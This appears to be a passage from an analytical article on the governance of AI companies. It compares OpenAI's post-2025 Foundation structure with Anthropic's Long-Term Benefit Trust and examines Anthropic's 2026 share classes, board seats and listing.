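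*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic built defenses against shareholders when the greater danger came from employees and technology suppliers. An ordinary employee wants a steady salary and may prefer a cautious company, but AI companies pay skilled researchers partly in stock because they cannot afford to pay them enough in cash. They have also given stock to the large companies that supply their computing power. The chapter calls these people and companies "superstakeholders". They want the stock to rise, as shareholders do, but they can also cripple the company by leaving.

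OpenAI fits this account well. It was arranging a sale of employees' shares when the board dismissed Altman, and outside investors began to pull out. The sale went ahead in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The chapter acknowledges that it is only speculating about the employees' motives, and in their letter the employees complained about the board's competence. Employees could also threaten to leave over safety. If enough of Anthropic's researchers joined because of its mission, that threat might restrain the company more than the trustees could.

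One of the chapter's remedies is to give employees more stock if the company meets safety goals and less if it has accidents. Somebody would have to measure safety, and according to the chapter, a body like Anthropic's Trust would be the most trustworthy judge. But such awards usually run for three years, and some dangers might not appear for decades. Another remedy is debt that converts into stock if the company abandons its mission, which would dilute the people who had pushed for the change. The company could use the borrowed money to pay employees in cash. However, few lenders may care enough about the mission to accept a low return. The chapter ends with the advice that citizens who take the risks seriously should not leave them to private arrangements.

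### Bringing in the law

Fan and Nguyen propose that state corporate law require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board, modeled on the audit, compensation and nominating committees of public companies. Its three members would be independent directors with expertise in AI safety. They would monitor the risks with help from inside and outside experts, recommend safety rules to the full board, and require regular audits.

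The two professors prefer this proposal to the Trust, whose trustees can replace directors but cannot overrule a decision. They worry that high turnover among the trustees would let the directors wait out demands they dislike. A committee would be closer to the decisions and would probably learn about test results sooner. But under the proposal it could only make recommendations, and stockholders would presumably still choose the board it came from. A state's corporate law also covers only companies incorporated there. OpenAI and Anthropic chose Delaware, while Elon Musk's xAI chose Nevada and had Musk as its only director.

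OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 produced a committee with more power. OpenAI had planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would hold a large stake but not control. It needed the consent of the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates. After discussions with them, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced in October that the state would not object.

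The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the business. Its safety committee can halt a release even if the model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. The differences from Anthropic as it stood in mid-2026 are considerable:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the board | The Foundation elects all directors | The trustees elect four of seven |
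| Financial stake of the electing body | 26% of the company | None |
| Directors' duty on safety questions | Consider only the mission | Balance the mission, profit and other interests |
| Power to stop a release | The Foundation's safety committee and the board | The board |
| Investors' power to end the arrangement | None | A large enough supermajority |
| Outside enforcement | Two state attorneys general | The company and some large, long-standing stockholders |

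The last difference is probably the most important. An attorney general does not need to own stock or care about its price, and can object if the Foundation appoints directors who ignore the mission. At least in theory, this fills the gap that *Amoral Drift* identified in the Trust. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general have the will, means or political influence to do this well. An official with many other duties may also struggle to judge whether a new model is safe.

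The Foundation might not use its powers either. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory", since the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman was arguably an attempt to do so, but it failed. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for such people "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The settlement partly addresses this. It bars the safety committee's chair from sitting on the company's board, and it required the Foundation to have at least two directors from outside that board within a year.

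Fried and Reiter think that this design carries more risk of double trouble than Anthropic's, because investors cannot remove the guardians. They do not expect another crisis soon, since OpenAI's present directors have seen what happened to their predecessors. Fried also told Gioino that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to sell shares to the public at a good price, the company might ask the attorneys general to relax the agreement. OpenAI would at least have to persuade both of them, whereas Anthropic's stockholders could change the Trust without any public official's approval.

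## The Trust in practice and after Anthropic's stock market listing, 2024 to 2026

The trustees elected their first director, Jay Kreps of the data software company Confluent, in May 2024. A year later they elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) reported in February that Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and GM and an official in the first Trump administration, had joined the board. Anthropic did not say who had chosen Liddell, but loops worked out by elimination that the trustees had. On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that the trustees had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

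When Narasimhan joined the board, directors chosen by the trustees held four of its seven seats, their first majority. By AI Lab Watch's dates, the trustees had been entitled to elect a majority since November 2024, about seventeen months earlier. The final deadline was May 2027, more than a year away. The board had meanwhile grown from five seats to seven, which left room for both Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, to remain directors. On the five-seat board planned in 2023, a third seat for the trustees would have left the holders of voting common stock with only one.

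The majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops, and the trustees had not replaced him by late October. That left three directors the trustees had chosen and three others. Under the certificate of incorporation as Anthropic amended it in September, the chief executive breaks a tied board vote if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. If the board had split between those two groups, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would have decided the question. The trustees could have prevented this at any time by electing a replacement for Kreps.

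There is no public case of the trustees removing a director or of their directors outvoting management. Private influence would not appear in the public record, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the trustees have changed any decision.

The trustees have one place to comment in public, a commentary of about two pages at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The company plans to publish such a report every year. In it, the company assesses itself under five headings, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith. But the company publishes the report, and according to loops the trustees have no duty to make public filings of their own.

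### Trustees who came and went

Only one of the five original trustees, the chair Neil Buddy Shah, was still serving in October 2026. Jason Matheny left in December 2023, and Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. Stokel-Walker reported that Christiano became a director of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026 and also observes meetings of OpenAI's commercial board without a vote.

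The newer trustees come mostly from government and policy. Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank, joined in June 2025. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had joined. Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, followed in July, and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs in October.

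Cuéllar was a trustee for about seven months. In August he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). There is no public evidence that the prospect of a job affected what he did as a trustee. However, the move exposes a gap in the trust's design. Trustees may not have a financial stake in Anthropic while they serve, but a trustee who hopes for a well-paid job there also has a financial interest, and so a reason to stay on good terms with the executives. In 2023, Morley and colleagues mentioned no waiting period before a trustee could take a job at Anthropic. A wait of a year or two would help, though it might make good trustees harder to recruit.

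His departure also left the Trust with three of its five trustees until Stubbs arrived. If the trustees decide by a majority of those serving, two people could have chosen a director that September. The trustees fill vacancies both on the Trust and among the Class T directors, so the empty seats look more like the result of slow recruiting by busy people than of pressure from the company, though the effect on the board was the same.

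Christiano was the original trustee best known for technical work on AI safety, and none of the four trustees serving in October 2026 has that background. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That phrase could also describe the directors the trustees have elected, who have mostly run large companies. Two of them, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee.

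### The September 2026 certificate

Anthropic amended its certificate in September to prepare for the listing. Holders of common stock elected two directors (the Amodeis), holders of voting preferred stock elected one (Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital), and the trustees elected four. The amendment also combined the Trust's 1,000 Class T shares into a single share with the same powers.

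The clause with the 61% threshold that Fried and Reiter had found was gone. loops suspects that a private agreement still gives the investors' director some special powers. The company still had to notify the trustees before transferring a sufficiently capable model.

The certificate contained no stockholder override. It did allow the Class T stock to be converted into ordinary common stock, but only with the consent of the trustees and supermajorities of several classes of stockholders. Any override was therefore probably in the trust agreement, which was still private. The certificate also referred to a private "Voting Agreement" that the Trust had apparently signed, and loops thought this agreement might restrict whom the trustees could elect.

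### Five classes of stock

On October 26 Anthropic filed its prospectus, which described another set of voting rights that would take effect with the listing. Anthropic would have five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general stockholder vote | None |
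| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | Public investors, the founders and other stockholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |

Amazon and Google cannot vote their Class N shares, but the shares generally convert to voting Class A stock when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Anthropic also put Class N shares worth about 5% of the company into a fund for charitable and similar purposes.

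The Class F share is the main novelty. It carries 501 votes for every 499 that the Class A stock carries, however many new shares Anthropic sells. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that the fund's 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. Those figures imply roughly 17 billion shares in total, of which the founders own about a tenth. Their Class A stock and the Class F share together give them at least 55% of the general vote.

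A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share, so four are enough while all seven remain. If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders. The share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the founders as members for 90 days. If only three remain, two of them could therefore control most of the general vote. The founders may also choose to give up control ten years after the listing, according to a TechCrunch report that 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) relayed in Chinese.

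Anthropic told investors that the co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The founders also had a practical reason to want supervoting shares. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* pointed out that without them, the seven founders, who held roughly equal stakes, would have had limited voting power after the IPO. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would have reduced that power further.

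### Who controls the board

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trustees do not choose, so the founders can now pick all three. The seat that Anthropic reserved for investors in 2023 no longer exists. Razavi was still a director in late October, but after the listing she would need the founders' support to win an election.

On a full board, the trustees' directors outnumber the founders' by four to three. They can stop a model release that the other three support only if all four vote against it. With one Class T seat empty, the board can tie, and reports on the October filing do not make clear whether the chief executive kept the casting vote after the listing.

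One of the four directors the trustees choose is a "designated" director, according to the TechCrunch report. If the trustees nominate someone for that seat, or try to remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the question to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The employees presumably vote through Class E stock.

The trustees can therefore be sure of only three seats. The founders are also sure of three, and in a dispute the employees could decide the seventh. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus in much the same way and writes that the founders and the employees together can overrule the Trust. It is unclear who would fill the seventh seat if the employees rejected the trustees' nominee. If it stayed empty, the board would be evenly divided.

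TechCrunch compared this rule to the events at OpenAI in 2023, where employees without any formal power forced a board to back down. Anthropic's employees have formal power, but only over one seat. A vote may be better than a mass threat to resign, since it has rules and leaves the company intact. But the voters work for the executives and own company stock, so they are not neutral in a dispute over whether to delay a profitable product.

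The nominating committee is not neutral either, because it includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who can help decide whether to challenge one of the trustees' choices. Nasdaq normally expects a listed company to have independent directors choose its nominees, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has most of the power to elect directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the trustees' power over the board, as Reuters explained in a report that KSL published as *Who controls powerful AI?*, and it has used the exemption to put Amodei on the committee.

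### How the Trust could end

The stockholder override appears to have survived. TechCrunch reported that the Trust continues until 85% of ordinary stockholders vote to end it, or until the trustees decide to withdraw and the board approves. The old certificate set the same percentage for a combined stockholder vote from November 2025.

TechCrunch mentioned the 85% rule while describing the period after the founders give up control. Press reports do not make clear whether the rule also applies before then, or whether the Class F share counts toward it. If the Class F share counts, outside investors, who have less than half of the votes, cannot end the Trust without the founders. The founders could end it with about 70% of the Class A votes, including their own. If only Class A stock counts, the founders would need more than 15% of it to block a change on their own. They may or may not have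 that much now, and they will have less as they give shares away.

The second way out differs from the 2023 plan, which ended the directors' role in amending the Trust once the trustees could elect a majority of the board. The rule TechCrunch described would let the trustees withdraw with the approval of a board they had mostly chosen. Stockholders would apparently have no vote.

The trust agreement should settle some of these questions. On October 22, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed. The agreement became public days later, according to Rijo. However, the press accounts of the override do not quote the clause, so they are not enough to confirm how the 85% is calculated or whether investors have other rights to change the Trust.

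If the Class T stock disappears or passes to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors will still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. Anthropic said it had planned for such events to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". But the public benefit provisions are weak on their own, and without the Trust, the directors' attention to the mission would depend mostly on who elected them.

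Once the Class F share is gone, the board will also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. On a board of seven, someone would then need at least two annual elections to win a majority. Companies once widely used staggered boards to discourage hostile takeovers, and Anthropic has long worried about the wrong people gaining control of its AI. While the Trust exists, a hostile bidder could win at most three seats anyway, so the staggered terms will matter most if the Trust has ended too.

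### The 2023 terms and the 2026 terms

| Feature | As planned in 2023 | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees' seats on the board | One of five, rising to three | Four of seven |
| Limits on their choice of directors | None described | Employees may vote on one of the four |
| Other seats | One for preferred stock, one for voting common stock | Three, decided by the founders' general vote |
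| Choice of new trustees | By the existing trustees | By the existing trustees |
| Ending the Trust without the trustees | An unpublished supermajority that rises over time | Reportedly 85% of ordinary stockholders |
| Ending it with the trustees' agreement | With the stockholders, or at first with the directors | Reportedly with the board's approval |
| Trust agreement | Private | Reportedly filed with the prospectus |

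The trustees' formal position has changed less than the investors'. Much of the early criticism assumed that a few large investors could cancel the Trust, which seems less likely now that the founders have most of the general vote. The trustees have instead become more dependent on the founders. Stockholders can do little to stop the two groups when they agree. The founders control three seats, share control of the committee that can contest a fourth, and manage the people who would vote on it, which gives them an advantage in any disagreement with the trustees.

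None of the published accounts credits Morley with the 2026 changes. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus lists lawyers from Wilson Sonsini, his co-authors' firm, but not Morley, Berger or Simmerman.

### Reactions to the listing

The plainest complaint came from investors, who would have little say in the company. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. Large investors have objected to unequal voting rights for years, though they often buy the shares anyway. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their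 first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Unequal votes may not be the cause, since founders with the most promising companies can probably demand better terms.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press an example of what the structure might prevent. Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter than its advisers thought it was worth, and Gadinis said its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought Musk unfit to run it. A public benefit corporation's directors can take such doubts into account. The same report, published as ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), also quoted experts who think the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when that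 benefit becomes costly, for example if competition from less restricted Chinese models leads Anthropic to reconsider its safeguards.

Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, called the structure "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen". He told Stokel-Walker on the day of the listing, November 19, that it was also something of a gamble on the character of five people. He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees might help preserve the mission or might cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The objection about independence has weakened over time, since Shah is the only one of the first trustees left, but those trustees and their successors chose all the later ones.

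Frazier also could not find an explicit statement in the prospectus of who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, which leaves the executives and the board. The Wall Street Journal's description of a trust that can block important decisions is therefore accurate only if the directors chosen by the trustees block them.

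Nine days before the listing, Frazier discussed the prospectus with Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor who studies unequal voting rights and companies' duties to people other than stockholders. Their conversation, *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), was about what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. So far, Anthropic relies on both the founders' votes and the trustees' seats, and only the trustees have to give up any financial stake in the result.
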